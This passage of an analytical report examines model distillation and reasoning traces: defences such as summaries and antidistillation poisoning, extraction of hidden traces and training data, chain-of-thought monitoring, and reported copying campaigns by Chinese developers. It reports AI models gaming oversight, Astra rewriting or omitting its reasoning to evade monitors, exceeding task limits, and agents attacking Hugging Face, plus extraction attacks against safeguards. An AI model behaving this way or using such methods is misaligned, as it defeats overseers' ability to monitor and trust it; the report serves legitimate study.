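OpenAI's comparison may in turn overstate the benefit of full traces. Its baseline student learned from summaries as users see them, whereas the summaries Javaheri and colleagues used were worthless until another model expanded them. If OpenAI didn't expand its summaries in a similar way, a determined copier could have made better use of the same visible material. But the baseline also included the teacher's interactions with tools, which record what the teacher did at every step. This may be why that student was competitive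 at all.

So the studies can all be right. On current evidence, full traces give a student model a head start that reinforcement learning largely erases on short problems but may not erase on long, difficult ones. Settling this would require comparing full and rebuilt traces on long tasks, with a large student model, and publishing the scores at each budget.

### What raw traces are worth to an insider

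Access to raw traces gives an insider less of an advantage than the secrecy around them suggests, at least when the buyer can do reinforcement learning. An employee whose coding tool shows only summaries could still take most of what such a buyer needs. Javaheri and colleagues describe the extra processing as cheap compared with the reinforcement learning that follows it.

Summaries also take up less space than full traces. Zhang and colleagues estimate that GPT-5 mini's hidden traces averaged about 3,200 tokens and its summaries about 690. At the same ratio, the 32 GB of traces in the nine-day example would shrink to about 7 GB, not counting the answers. Collecting summaries wouldn't be faster, because the model has to write each trace in full before it can be summarised.

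Raw traces are worth more to a buyer who can't do large-scale reinforcement learning. Javaheri and colleagues call it the most compute-intensive part of training after pretraining, and a group without enough chips may have to stop at fine-tuning, where every study found an advantage for full traces. A company or state with plenty of chips might also want the traces because, if OpenAI's result holds up, they help most when the buyer intends to run the finished model for a long time on difficult tasks.

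In either case, most of the insider's advantage comes from access to the model, not from the traces. Customers can collect summaries from a released model, but nothing from one that only the company's staff can use. They also can't collect examples of skills that the public version withholds, such as hacking. Nor can they reconstruct the newer model's reasoning from an older model's summaries.

### Summaries and poisoned traces as defences

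The standard defence against the copying of reasoning traces is to show customers a summary instead. This takes little away from honest users and makes copiers do extra work. But a summary must be informative to be useful, and information that helps a user can also help train a student model. Javaheri and colleagues expect any defence that works on one response at a time to fail for this reason. For example, a mathematician who asks for a proof and someone collecting proofs to train a model both need every step.

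A model can also put detailed reasoning into its visible answer if someone asks for it. The Frontier Model Forum describes copiers who have a model grade other answers and explain its criteria, the errors it found and how it weighed them. The explanation shows copiers how the model judges quality, even if they can't see its hidden trace.

Another approach leaves the trace visible but makes it bad training material. Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*, change the probabilities from which the teacher picks each token. In simplified form, the new probability of token *i* is

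p′ᵢ ∝ pᵢ × exp(λdᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the teacher's original probability, and dᵢ is an estimate of how much training on that token would hurt a student's performance. The developer doesn't know which student model the copier will train, so it estimates dᵢ with a stand-in model. The constant λ sets the strength of the poisoning, and when it is zero the teacher's output is unchanged.

If an odd token has a probability of 0.001, its λd is 5, and d is zero for all the others, its weight rises by a factor of 148. After the probabilities are rescaled to add up to one, the teacher picks it about 13 percent of the time. Zico Kolter, one of the method's inventors, showed what such text looks like in a talk also called *Antidistillation Sampling*. Most of a trace was reasonable, but fragments of computer code appeared in the answer to a problem about schoolchildren's money. At a setting where the teacher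 was still right 80 percent of the time, the student's accuracy fell from 62 percent to about 45. Kolter said he was sure people could get around the method.

Javaheri and colleagues tested whether the damage lasts. They poisoned a teacher at strengths that cut its performance by 10, 30 and 86 percent, trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on the resulting outputs, and then applied reinforcement learning. The scores are averages over the same three mathematics tests.

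| Material copied first | Student after distillation | Student after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.3 | 40.3 |
| Unpoisoned traces | 38.0 | 40.6 |
| Teacher's performance cut by 10% | 34.9 | 40.8 |
| Teacher's performance cut by 30% | 30.7 | 41.3 |
| Teacher's performance cut by 86% | 13.1 | 34.3 |

The two milder levels had no lasting effect. The strongest did, but at that level the teacher got almost everything wrong. The researchers think even a 10 percent loss would probably be too much for a commercial product.

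This is weaker evidence against the defence than it looks. After reinforcement learning, the student trained on clean traces was only 0.3 points ahead of the one that had copied nothing, so the poison had hardly any benefit to remove. The Minerva Math result is more informative because clean traces gave a 2.5-point advantage there, and the mildly poisoned students kept nearly all of it.

With Llama-3.2-3B as the student, the result was the reverse. Before reinforcement learning, the student trained on clean traces scored 18.5 percent, and the students whose teachers had lost 10 and 30 percent scored 17.1 and 14.0. Afterwards the scores were 27.9, 22.3 and 21.4, so the gaps had widened. Both poisoned students finished below the 24.3 percent that reinforcement learning achieved alone, so the copier would have done better to copy nothing. Javaheri and colleagues suggest that the poisoning may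 simply have made the teacher worse. That wouldn't matter to a developer who wanted to make copying pointless, but its own customers would be just as badly affected.

How a developer tests such a defence therefore matters a lot. Javaheri and colleagues cite section 5.1.1 of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report as an evaluation that measured the student straight after distillation, with no reinforcement learning. Further training could remove any protection measured this way, as it did for Qwen, or increase it, as it did for Llama.

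Copiers may also adapt to a defence during distillation. *The Distillation Game* (Allouah, Haghifam and colleagues, 2026) found that student models that did so recovered substantially more mathematical ability than the usual tests suggest. In this stricter test, defences that need more computation lost much of their apparent advantage over one that needs little, which mixes the teacher's predictions with those of a stand-in student. RAND's *Countering Model Distillation* (2026) argues that technical measures would probably not be enough even if they worked fairly well, because raising the cost of copying or lowering the quality of the result is unlikely to remove the incentive to copy.

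### The same defences inside a company

Developers built these defences for the responses they send to customers. A summary doesn't hide the trace from staff whose work gives them the original, and reconstruction would work for employees who see only the summary.

Poisoning is different because it changes the text as the model writes it, so no clean copy of that response exists. In principle, this would hinder copying by insiders as much as by customers, but a developer would have good reasons to leave it off for internal use. Its staff would get worse answers, its monitors would read traces containing nonsense, and it could no longer train its smaller models on the larger one's output without harming them. The developer could poison outputs only for selected accounts, but it would first have to decide which employees not to trust.

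## What traces disclose about training, and why developers hide them

Reasoning traces can be used to train a student model, but they also reflect how the developer trained the teacher. A rival that could work out that method would gain more than a copied model, because it could reuse the method on its own next model. Outputs reveal some of a model's training text and many of its habits, but very little about the training method.

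### Habits left by reinforcement learning

When OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, it published several traces of an early version working on hard problems. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) credits reinforcement learning with teaching the model to split difficult steps into simpler ones and to change its approach when one isn't working. Readers could look for both habits in the traces, but only OpenAI's explanation linked them to reinforcement learning. Muennighoff and colleagues later gave a student model similar habits without reinforcement learning, by fine-tuning it on a thousand traces from another model. A trace that shows these habits is therefore weak evidence of how the model learned them.

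A trace can also repeat rules that the developer taught the model. OpenAI trained o1 on its safety rules and on how to reason about them, so a raw trace on a borderline request may restate the relevant rule. The reader would learn the rule, and perhaps its wording, but not which examples OpenAI used to teach it or how OpenAI scored the model's answers.

In some traces, the model reasons about the grading itself. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports that OpenAI, when testing GPT-6 Astra, found cases of "oversight gaming", its term for a model considering how someone is testing or watching it and then behaving in a way that could distort the result. Reinforcement learning is a plausible cause, since a model that anticipates what a grader will reward tends to score well. But pretraining data also includes a lot of writing about AI tests, and the trace alone can't show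 whether the model learned to reason this way from pretraining or from reinforcement learning.

Even a clear change in behaviour can have several causes. Suppose an employee notices that a new internal model's traces are half as long as its predecessor's, with no loss of accuracy. The developer may have deducted points for every thousand tokens, stopped attempts at a fixed length, or fine-tuned the model on shortened traces first. A rival who heard about this would benefit from knowing that shorter reasoning can work, but would still have to find a way to train a model to do it.

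### A training document recovered from Claude

In late 2025, a user named Richard Weiss noticed that the system message (the developer's standing instructions to the model) that Claude Opus 4.5 reported having sometimes included a section called "soul_overview". In an account quoted by the programmer Willison (2025), Weiss says he was used to Claude models inventing parts of this message, so hallucination was the obvious explanation. He then regenerated the response ten times, and the only difference he found was one missing parenthetical.

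Invented text rarely repeats so closely, because the software usually picks each token partly at random. If a model gave every token of a 1,000-token passage a probability of 99 percent, it would reproduce the whole passage exactly only about once in 23,000 attempts. Near-perfect repetition requires probabilities much closer to 1, which memorised text has. The argument is weaker if the software always picks the most likely token, because invented text would then repeat too. According to WinBuzzer's *Anthropic Confirms ‘Soul Document’ Used to Train Claude 4.5 Opus Character* (2025), Weiss also thought the text was "too lossy" to be something the company supplied with each request, but too exact in places to be a paraphrase.

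Amanda Askell of Anthropic confirmed that the text was based on a real document and that the company had trained Claude on it, including in supervised learning. The Decoder's *Leaked "Soul Doc" reveals how Anthropic programs Claude’s character* describes the document as instructions about the model's character, ethics and view of itself. Willison waited for Askell's confirmation before writing about it. He was right to be careful, because until then Weiss had a good inference about where the text came from but no way to check it.

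Anthropic responded by publishing the document. The full version, released in January 2026, is over 35,000 tokens long, more than ten times the length of the model's published system prompt, according to Willison (2026) in *Claude's new constitution*. A single output stream running at 100 tokens a second could produce that much text in under six minutes. Such a document is far easier to take than a distillation dataset, but a rival who had it would still not know how Anthropic turned it into training examples.

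### Training data recovered from open models

Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting alignment data in open models*, studied models whose developers had published their training data, which let them check what they recovered. They gave each model only the formatting that normally precedes a user's message and let it write what came next. This formatting typically appears only in post-training, the later stages in which developers shape a model's behaviour and skills, so the researchers expected text resembling the post-training data. In the largest test, the 13-billion-parameter model OLMo 2 generated a million samples, and the researchers compared each one with the 939,000 examples from the model's supervised fine-tuning.

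Comparing the texts character by character found almost no matches. One generated arithmetic question had the same wording and correct answer as a training example, but most of the wrong options were different. The character comparison scored the pair at 0.70, below the usual threshold of 0.9 for memorised text. Barbero and colleagues then compared embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, and the same pair scored 0.99. They estimate that character comparison misses at least 90% of the training examples a model reproduces.

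The broader measure has a weakness too, because the researchers chose its threshold by hand after looking at examples, and a model that has learned to write typical school problems will sometimes write one close to a training example by chance. Whether a match is memorized or coincidental matters a lot to someone trying to establish what a developer's dataset contained, but it may not matter to a copier, since a near-duplicate is about as good for training.

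The recovered text was good enough to train on. Barbero and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 twice, once on the original dataset and once on about 930,000 extracted samples. The table gives the percentage scores on six of their eight tests.

| Test | Trained on original data | Trained on extracted data |
|---|---|---|
| BBH (varied reasoning) | 49.4 | 51.6 |
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 61.2 | 60.5 |
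| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 73.8 | 78.5 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 20.8 | 17.1 |
| DROP (reading and counting) | 59.5 | 59.2 |
| IFE (following instructions) | 66.2 | 50.3 |

The extracted set contained about 850 million tokens, roughly what the account with 100 parallel streams could collect in a day. The large drop on instruction-following probably occurred because the model rarely produced examples of that kind. These scores do not prove memorisation, because any student trained on a teacher's questions and answers should improve, and the researchers used Gemini 2.5, a much stronger model, to filter and process the samples.

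Their most surprising result was that Open-Reasoner-Zero, an open model trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, wrote out some of its training questions word for word. Reinforcement learning never directly trains a model to reproduce the question, yet for some questions it had raised the probability of the exact text from about 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁵. At the higher probability, a given question should appear about once in the 100,000 samples that the researchers generated, rather than once in 100 billion. They don't know what causes the increase.

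They then rebuilt a whole dataset of this kind. After training a model on 57,000 questions, they extracted 100,000 samples from it, filtered them, and trained a fresh copy of the same base model on 57,000 of the remaining samples. The new model did about as well as the first on four mathematics benchmarks. But the base model was a Qwen model, which may improve even when the rewards are meaningless, so the similar scores are weaker evidence of the recovered questions' quality than they seem.

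Barbero and colleagues say that their method does not directly apply to closed models, because the company controls the formatting, and they regard the danger to those models as an open question. Inside a company, researchers who train and test checkpoints probably control the formatting, although an employee with only a chat window wouldn't. Such a researcher might recover hard training questions that took a team months to write. But without the dataset, which Barbero and colleagues had, the researcher could not tell the real questions from ones the model invented.

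### What outputs leave out

These cases differ in how much a reader can take directly from the text and how much needs support from elsewhere.

| What a rival might want to know | Evidence in the outputs | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| How the model works through a problem | Raw traces | Readable directly, as far as the model writes its reasoning down |
| Rules and documents it learned | Traces that restate them, long passages that repeat exactly | The text is readable, but its role in training is an inference until the developer confirms it |
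| Questions used in training | Samples the model reproduces | An inference, unless the dataset is available for comparison |
| Which training method produced a habit | Style and length of traces | A weak inference |
| Reward code, data mixture, computing power | Almost none | Invisible |

Reproduced samples can't reveal the data mixture because models don't reproduce their data evenly. Barbero and colleagues found that an example was more likely to be reproduced if it appeared in several versions or if earlier training data included something similar. A rival who recovered twice as many algebra questions as geometry questions could not conclude that the developer had trained on them in that ratio. Computing power is even harder to recover, since the number of chips and how long they ran affect an answer only through its quality.

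Official disclosures don't fill these gaps either. The European Union requires developers to publish a summary of their training content. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI names its web crawler, GPTBot, and describes the data it got from partners as "spanning a diverse set of domains and contexts".

DeepSeek-R1 is a good test of how much traces disclose, because from January 2025 anyone could read its full traces, download its weights and study a paper on its training. The paper describes simple rewards for correct answers and proper formatting. DeepSeek did not release the training data or code. Hugging Face started a public project, Open-R1, to rebuild them, which would have been unnecessary if the traces and weights had contained that information.

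### The reasons OpenAI gave in 2024

In its September 2024 announcement, OpenAI cited user experience, competitive advantage, and the option of monitoring the traces as considerations in its decision to hide o1's traces. Most of the explanation concerns monitoring. A trace can help reveal that a model is manipulating its user, for example, only if it reflects the model's actual reasoning. OpenAI therefore didn't want to train the trace to comply with its policies or to please users, since the model might learn to write acceptable reasoning and act on something else. But a trace without this training may contain unacceptable material, which the company didn't want to show customers.

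This seems to conflict with OpenAI's statement in the same announcement that it had built its safety policies into the model's chain of thought. The two are compatible if OpenAI taught the model to consider the rules but did not penalise it for what it wrote while doing so. OpenAI doesn't say explicitly in the announcement whether it did this.

OpenAI did not elaborate on the words "competitive advantage." Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, took the phrase to mean that OpenAI did not want other companies to train models on reasoning it had paid to develop. The monitoring argument explains why a company would avoid training a model to change its traces, but it is a weaker reason for hiding them, because a company could show an unedited trace with a warning. asimovaddendum, in *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent*, connects monitoring to hiding. Once customers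 can read the traces, the company has an incentive to clean them up during training, and that could teach the model to keep its bad intentions out of the text.

A company that shows raw traces also risks disclosing information that belongs to someone else. A model may repeat confidential instructions from the business that deployed it, or private details from a user's documents, while it decides what to leave out of the answer.

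### Open traces and the return to summaries

By contrast, DeepSeek released R1 with the whole trace visible in its app and API, and its licence allowed people to train other models on the output. A few weeks later, in February 2025, OpenAI began showing users a more detailed account of the reasoning of a smaller model, o3-mini, but still not the raw text.

Anthropic showed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's full reasoning when it released the model in February 2025, but began summarising long traces with Claude 4 in May. Google had let developers read the traces of its first Gemini reasoning models, which is how Muennighoff and colleagues collected theirs, but it also switched to summaries that May. By mid-2025, all three companies were hiding at least some of their best models' reasoning.

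Customers objected from the start. Willison, who builds software on language models, was unhappy with the decision to hide o1's traces because he wants to see how models arrive at a result. asimovaddendum adds that developers using o1 paid for every reasoning token without getting even the summary. At $20 per million tokens, a hidden trace of 10,000 tokens costs 20 cents, and the customer has to trust the company's count. Some developers had used Google's raw traces to find out why a prompt failed, and they complained when the traces disappeared.

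OpenAI conceded in 2024 that hiding the traces had disadvantages. To compensate, it trained the model to include any useful ideas from the trace in the answer, and it showed ChatGPT users a summary of the trace. This helps someone who wants to understand the answer, but it is less help to a developer looking for the point where the model misread an instruction, because a model trained to repeat useful ideas may leave that mistake out.

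OpenAI shows reasoning traces when it releases a model's weights. Its *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two open-weight models that classify content, and recommends reading their chain of thought to understand their decisions. Hiding it would be pointless, since anyone can run the models and see the traces. But unacceptable material in a trace is no less of a problem in an open model, so the difference in treatment suggests that competition accounts for much of the secrecy around closed models.

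By 2026, developers had a new safety argument for hiding traces. The Frontier Model Forum called reasoning traces a prime target for adversarial distillation. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Hartman, Jayaraman and colleagues, 2026), a study of ways to make traces less useful to copiers, warns that third parties can use them to get around a closed model's guardrails. In November, OpenAI said that its concerns went beyond intellectual property, because a student model could pick up hacking skills and then help with attacks that its teacher would have refused. The company's experiment on cyber skills gives this claim limited support. OpenAI also had commercial reasons to want the same policy, though that doesn't make the argument wrong.

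### Protections against trace extraction in 2026

Hiding a trace does not always stop people from getting it. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*, researchers recovered hidden traces from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models in July 2026, and the same attacks stopped working after the companies responded to the researchers' report.

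OpenAI described its strengthened defences on 20 November 2026, three days after it presented GPT-6.2 Astra and a companion model, GPT-6.2 Sol. It had tested them with automated attackers that adapted to the system's responses. Some attacks tried to recover reasoning from an earlier request, and others from the request in progress. Asianet Newsable reports all four success rates. The two columns on the right show how many attempts a copier would need, on average, to get a thousand traces if each attempt succeeded at the reported rate.

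| Reasoning targeted | GPT-6 Astra, original safeguards | GPT-6.2 Astra, new safeguards | Attempts per 1,000 traces, before | Attempts per 1,000 traces, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From an earlier request | 54.0% | 0.2% | 1,900 | 500,000 |
| From the current request | 22.9% | 0.9% | 4,400 | 111,000 |

A thousand good traces were enough to improve Muennighoff's student model, so the old success rates offered little protection against a copier willing to keep trying. At the new rates, the copier would need so many attempts that the campaign should be detectable.

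The rates are averages over six attacking models, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 notes, so the best attacker may have done considerably better. The press accounts don't mention an outside test or explain how OpenAI defined success, such as whether a partial trace counted. A skilled person may also find approaches that automated attackers miss, as the researchers did in July.

OpenAI changed several things at once, so the totals don't show which measure had the largest effect. It trained the models to recognise and refuse extraction attempts while still explaining their answers to people who ask for ordinary reasons. Some classifiers check incoming requests and others check the model's output, including the data it passes to software tools, according to OKDIARIO. The system also ties saved reasoning to the conversation that produced it and discards it if someone rewrites an earlier message.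 Older models with weaker protections can't read the new models' reasoning. OpenAI says it is extending some of these measures to GPT-6 Astra.

These measures leave the summary visible, and Javaheri and colleagues could use it to rebuild traces that worked nearly as well on hard mathematics. The measures protect the route that customers use, but someone who can open the company's own logs doesn't need to trick the model into revealing anything.

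### Readable traces inside the company

Developers need to keep traces because their safety work depends on reading them. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* lists chain-of-thought monitoring as a layer of defence alongside safety training, behavioural tests and code review. Gizmodo reports that the company has also said this monitoring helped its researchers reduce misaligned behaviour. A summary would be a poor substitute because it might leave out a sentence that a monitor needed.

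In August 2026, OpenAI extended this monitoring to all of Astra's work as an agent, including during training and evaluation. Automated monitors read the chain of thought and can trigger a security response to review and interrupt risky activity. Most traces therefore need no human reader, but flagged cases presumably do, and there can be many of them. Anthropic's monitor blocks only a tiny share of agent actions, but in August it blocked more than 21,000.

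After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, investigated. Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, wrote that their inquiry would have been much harder without transcripts of the chain of thought, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admite que GPT-6 Astra reduce la capacidad humana para vigilar* (2026). If OpenAI had deleted the traces to prevent their theft, it would have destroyed much of the evidence.

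The traces may be losing some of this value. OpenAI tested whether its models could alter their reasoning when told to, an ability it considers undesirable because a model could also use it to mislead a monitor. Financial Express reports that on traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra succeeded in 60.9 percent of cases, compared with 16.1 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7 percent for GPT-5.5 Thinking. In some successful simulated attacks at the highest reasoning settings, Astra wrote no reasoning and only issued commands to its tools. OpenAI cautions that its evidence of evasion comes largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. It has found no sign of reasoning hidden in innocent-looking text.

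A model that wrote down less of its reasoning would give copiers less to steal, but it would be harder to supervise. OpenAI says that keeping traces useful for monitoring is a core goal of its research, and it is also investigating methods that read the model's internal activations instead. If those methods worked well enough, a company could supervise its models while keeping fewer traces.

Most of the people known to have read raw traces are specialists. They include researchers who study monitoring at OpenAI and researchers who review agent sessions by hand at Anthropic. Redwood's investigators had transcripts from the Hugging Face attack. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported that Astra often recognised the limits of a task in its reasoning and then went beyond them. The institute's testers evidently saw at least some of that reasoning, but it is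 unclear whether they had the raw text or a summary.

There is little evidence about who else can read the traces. TechRadar's *OpenAI is reportedly upping security following rumored foreign threats* says that while OpenAI was developing o1, only pre-approved staff could discuss the model in shared office areas. That suggests few people had access in 2024, but the rule covered conversations and may not have matched the permissions on the logs. Astra's monitored work now includes training runs, evaluations and everyday agent tasks, so engineers who maintain the monitoring and storage systems may be able to open traces they have no reason to read.

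## The DeepSeek allegations and the campaigns reported since

Nobody has publicly reported an insider handing an unreleased model's outputs to a rival for training. The best evidence on large-scale output extraction concerns outsiders, mostly Chinese developers. American companies and agencies have accused them of querying released models through customer accounts, many of them fraudulent. The accusers published far more figures in 2026 than in 2025, but still very little that anyone else can check.

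### The 2025 accusations against DeepSeek

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. Nine days later, Bloomberg's *Microsoft Probing If DeepSeek-Linked Group Took OpenAI Data* (2025) reported that Microsoft and OpenAI were investigating whether a group linked to DeepSeek had taken OpenAI's outputs without permission. According to unnamed sources, Microsoft's security researchers saw people extract a large amount of data through OpenAI's API in the autumn of 2024 and believed they might be linked to DeepSeek. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, alerted OpenAI. The timing is consistent with that suspicion, since R1 came out shortly afterwards, but the sources did not say how much data was taken or why the researchers suspected DeepSeek.

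David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, told Fox News there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models, but did not describe it. OpenAI said only that it was reviewing indications that DeepSeek "may have inappropriately distilled" its models, and promised to share more.

In its April 2025 report, *DeepSeek Unmasked*, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party considered it highly likely that DeepSeek had used unlawful distillation. The report included a statement from OpenAI, much firmer than the one in January, that DeepSeek employees had got around the company's safeguards to extract reasoning, and had also used its models to grade answers and to filter and rework training data. The committee published OpenAI's conclusions without the logs or account records behind them.

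Members of the public could see for themselves that DeepSeek's V3, the model on which R1 was built, sometimes identified itself as ChatGPT. This is weak evidence of a deliberate campaign, because by 2024 people had posted a lot of ChatGPT's writing online, and any developer that trained on web pages would have collected some of it.

### DeepSeek's answer in *Nature*

DeepSeek replied in September 2025, when *Nature* published its paper on R1 together with the reviewers' questions and the company's answers. DeepSeek's researchers wrote that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models. They acknowledged that some web pages used to train the base model contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so the base model might have learned from them indirectly, but they denied adding such text on purpose.

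DeepSeek's best evidence is R1-Zero, an earlier model described in the same paper. It learned to reason at length through reinforcement learning alone, with rewards for correct answers and no example traces. Other groups have since had success with similar training, so DeepSeek could plausibly have built a reasoning model without OpenAI's traces. Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, who reviewed the paper, found DeepSeek's denial convincing for this reason, though he said he couldn't be completely sure that it hadn't used the traces.

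However, DeepSeek did fine-tune R1's base model on thousands of example traces before reinforcement learning. It says it made them by rewriting R1-Zero's output. Muennighoff and colleagues got large gains from a thousand traces, so even a small number of stolen ones could have mattered at this stage. DeepSeek never released the dataset, so outsiders can't rule out that it included some. The denial is also narrower than the accusation, because it concerns what R1 learned to imitate and doesn't address whether DeepSeek used OpenAI's models as graders or filters.

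### The disclosures of February 2026

OpenAI sent the same House committee another account of the subject in a February 2026 memo. Just Security quotes the memo's claim that DeepSeek employees "developed code to access U.S. AI models" and collect their outputs. The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* reports that OpenAI also accepted that distillation has legitimate uses, but said it does not allow people to use its outputs to build "imitation frontier AI models." The memo added some detail on methods to the April 2025 statement, but the public again had to take OpenAI's word for it.

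In the same week, Google published a report on attempts to clone Gemini. In one case, it counted more than 100,000 prompts designed to make the model write out its reasoning, apparently so that someone could reproduce that reasoning in languages other than English. Google did not say who was responsible, but it described the actors behind such attempts in general as commercially motivated.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published on 23 February, gave the most detailed account. Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of holding over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000, about 1 percent of the total, to DeepSeek, the most famous of the three. DeepSeek's alleged uses of Claude included grading answers for reinforcement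 learning and writing out the reasoning that might lie behind a finished response.

Anthropic also explained that it identified the companies by comparing internet addresses, payment methods and request metadata. The metadata led to specific researchers at DeepSeek and matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. The timing of MiniMax's campaign also fitted the company's public product plans. Anthropic caught that campaign while it was running, and reports that MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. Outsiders can't see the records, but the claims are specific enough for the accused companies to contest point by point, which was hardly possible with the 2025 statements.

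### The larger campaigns that followed

Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) describes an April White House memo in which Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused mostly China-based actors of using proxy accounts and jailbreaks to extract capabilities from American models. In June, Anthropic wrote to two senators about Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models. According to a report carried by Euronext, Anthropic said operators affiliated with Alibaba had used almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June.

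By September, Anthropic was reporting much higher figures. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers seven Chinese developers and gives totals for five of them.

| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | What the developer did with Claude, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | Collected reasoning for training Qwen models |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | Answered its own customers and saved exchanges for training |
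| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | Answered its own customers and extracted reasoning |
| Zhipu (Z.AI) | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | Extracted reasoning, then had Claude clean it |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | Turned its users' sessions into training data |

These totals overstate the number of training examples. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some customers' requests to Claude and passed off its answers as their own models' work. Such exchanges are useful even if nobody trains on them, and Anthropic says only that Moonshot saved at least some of them. Zhipu used most of its exchanges in one ten-day period to clean reasoning it had already collected.

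Forwarding customers' requests also gave the developers prompts from people doing real work, which natolambert says are often the hardest ingredient to obtain. Xiaomi offered its MiMo-V2-Pro model free for a trial period and later replayed users' sessions through Claude. Anthropic suspects that Xiaomi ran the trial for this purpose, because most of the copying began as the trial was ending. The timing is suggestive, but companies also commonly use free trials to launch products.

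Some developers could collect outputs without sending the requests themselves. SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors, which had obtained them from intermediaries that logged their users' conversations with Claude. MiniMax used a shell company to set up a reselling service that offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. Anthropic concludes that MiniMax wanted to harvest the conversations. An account-by-account search for copying would miss much of this, because the people typing the prompts may not have known that anyone was saving their conversations.

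On 30 September, OpenAI also reported a campaign against its models. In *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, OpenAI dates the first activity to early July and says that the operators tried to recover hidden reasoning. On 24 and 25 July, OpenAI saw 16,000 suspicious requests from more than 4,000 users. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, reports that the number of suspicious users had reached 15,000 by 28 July, when OpenAI stopped the campaign.

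OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" of this activity to people associated with Moonshot, but wasn't sure whether all the operators were part of the same group. Johnson points out that OpenAI's post gave no technical evidence for the attribution, and the company declined to add any "for security reasons". Tom's Hardware notes that OpenAI also didn't say how many of the users had links to Moonshot or how often the requests worked. Anthropic's report, published earlier that month, makes the attribution more plausible, because it describes Moonshot recovering Claude's hidden reasoning in a similar way. But by then researchers had published a paper on the same weakness, so the method alone doesn't identify who used it.

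### The dates in the agencies' advisory

The NSA, CISA and FBI made their own accusations on 8 September in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), a joint advisory. The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens since at least late 2024, likely with the Chinese government's knowledge. All of these companies except StepFun appear in Anthropic's September report, which also includes Xiaomi and SenseTime.

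The advisory lists the American models that each company supposedly copied. *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (Stan, 2026) calls the list unusually specific. This detail also makes the claims easier to test. According to the agencies, DeepSeek distilled 12 models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. Most of those models did not exist when DeepSeek first released R1 and V3, but the agencies may have meant later versions, since DeepSeek kept both names for updated models. The table shows which of the listed models were available at each release.

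| DeepSeek release | Date | Listed models newly available by then |
|---|---|---|
| V3 | 26 December 2024 | GPT-4, GPT-4o |
| R1 | 20 January 2025 | none |
| V3-0324 | 24 March 2025 | Claude 3.7 |
| R1-0528 | 28 May 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview, Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview, Claude Sonnet 4 |
| V3.1 | 21 August 2025 | Grok 4, Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 |
| V3.2 | 1 December 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |

The table leaves out "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", which are not official names. The first could be GPT-4o mini, from July 2024, or GPT-4.1 mini, from April 2025. The second is presumably GPT-4.1 nano, also from April 2025.

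Later versions of V3 could account for the whole list, but later versions of R1 for only part of it. The last separate version of R1 was the May 2025 update, which came out before Grok 4, Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so no version of R1 could have learned from them. Claude Sonnet 4 came out only six days before that update, which left almost no time to collect its answers and train on them.

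Even on a generous reading of the model names, the agencies' time frame conflicts with their list of models. The agencies say the copying ended in "mid-2025", but Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 were released in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September, so either the period or the list is wrong. The agencies may have combined a record of every model DeepSeek had queried with the names of DeepSeek's two best-known models, though nothing in the advisory confirms this.

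Other entries suggest hasty editing. Moonshot's list includes both Gemini 2.5 Flash-Image and Nano Banana, which are two names for the same Google model. It also includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI gives away under a licence that lets people train on its outputs.

The mistakes make the advisory poor evidence about the original R1, but they don't show that the accusations are false. DeepSeek's list omits OpenAI's o1, the obvious source for anyone who wanted to copy reasoning in late 2024. The listed OpenAI models that were definitely available before R1's release were ordinary chat models. They could have supplied answers or grades, but they had no long hidden reasoning traces to extract.

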